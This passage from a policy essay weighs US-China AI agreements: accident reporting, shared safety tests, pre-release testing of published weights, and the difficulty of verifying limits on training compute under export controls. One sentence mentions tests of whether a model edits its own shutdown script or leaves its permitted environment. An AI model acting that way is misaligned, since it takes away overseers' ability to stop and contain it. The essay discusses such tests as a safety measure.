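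Neither country could easily tell if the other had failed to report an accident that stayed inside a laboratory. But those accidents are the least likely to start a crisis between the two countries, so the reporting channel would be worth having even if governments reported only accidents whose effects crossed a border.

### Tests, releases and training

Chinese and Western testers already share some methods, including UK AISI's Inspect software. Officials could begin by sharing tests that would be of little use to attackers, such as whether a model edits the script meant to shut it down or leaves the environment it was told to stay in. They would have to be more careful about sharing hacking and biology tests, because attackers could use a set of working attacks and a developer could train its model on the questions.

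The two sides wouldn't be equally open to inspection. American officials can download Kimi K3 and repeat any test that Moonshot reports, while Chinese officials can't do the same with a closed American model. In return, Beijing might reasonably ask for supervised access to the American model, or for test results from a laboratory in a third country.

When a developer publishes weights, an agreement to withhold dangerous models would easily meet the nine-month condition in the example, as the quick tests of K3 showed. But testing published weights detects a dangerous model too late to stop its release. The agreement would have to require tests before release, and each government would have to tell the other at least which version of the test a model had passed.

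The easiest agreement would be two matching national rules. Beijing could require a test of a model's hacking ability before its weights leave China, and Washington could make its voluntary thirty-day testing programme compulsory. Neither government would need to call this a treaty or accept inspectors. Trump's dislike of new rules is the main obstacle on the American side, but he might accept a Chinese promise not to publish the most dangerous weights as a gain for American security. These rules wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened before any release.

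Limits on training would cover such models earlier, but they are much harder to check. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 30,000 H200 chips would draw roughly 21 megawatts for the chips alone. Satellites and electricity records might reveal a site of that size, but they couldn't show whether its chips were being used to train a new model or serve customers. A developer could also split the training among several sites or rent chips abroad. To be confident of compliance, inspectors would need records from inside the data centres, but those records would also reveal a company's methods.

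The two countries would also have trouble agreeing on where to set the limit. A common limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run would stop American developers, who have probably passed that figure, from scaling up further, but would let the largest Chinese runs grow about fivefold. Freezing each country at its present level would instead make America's lead permanent.

American export controls make inspection even harder. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). An inspector who counted a Chinese developer's chips would also learn which ones it had obtained despite the controls. Beijing is unlikely to allow such a count unless Washington first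 promises not to use it to cut off the supply of those chips.
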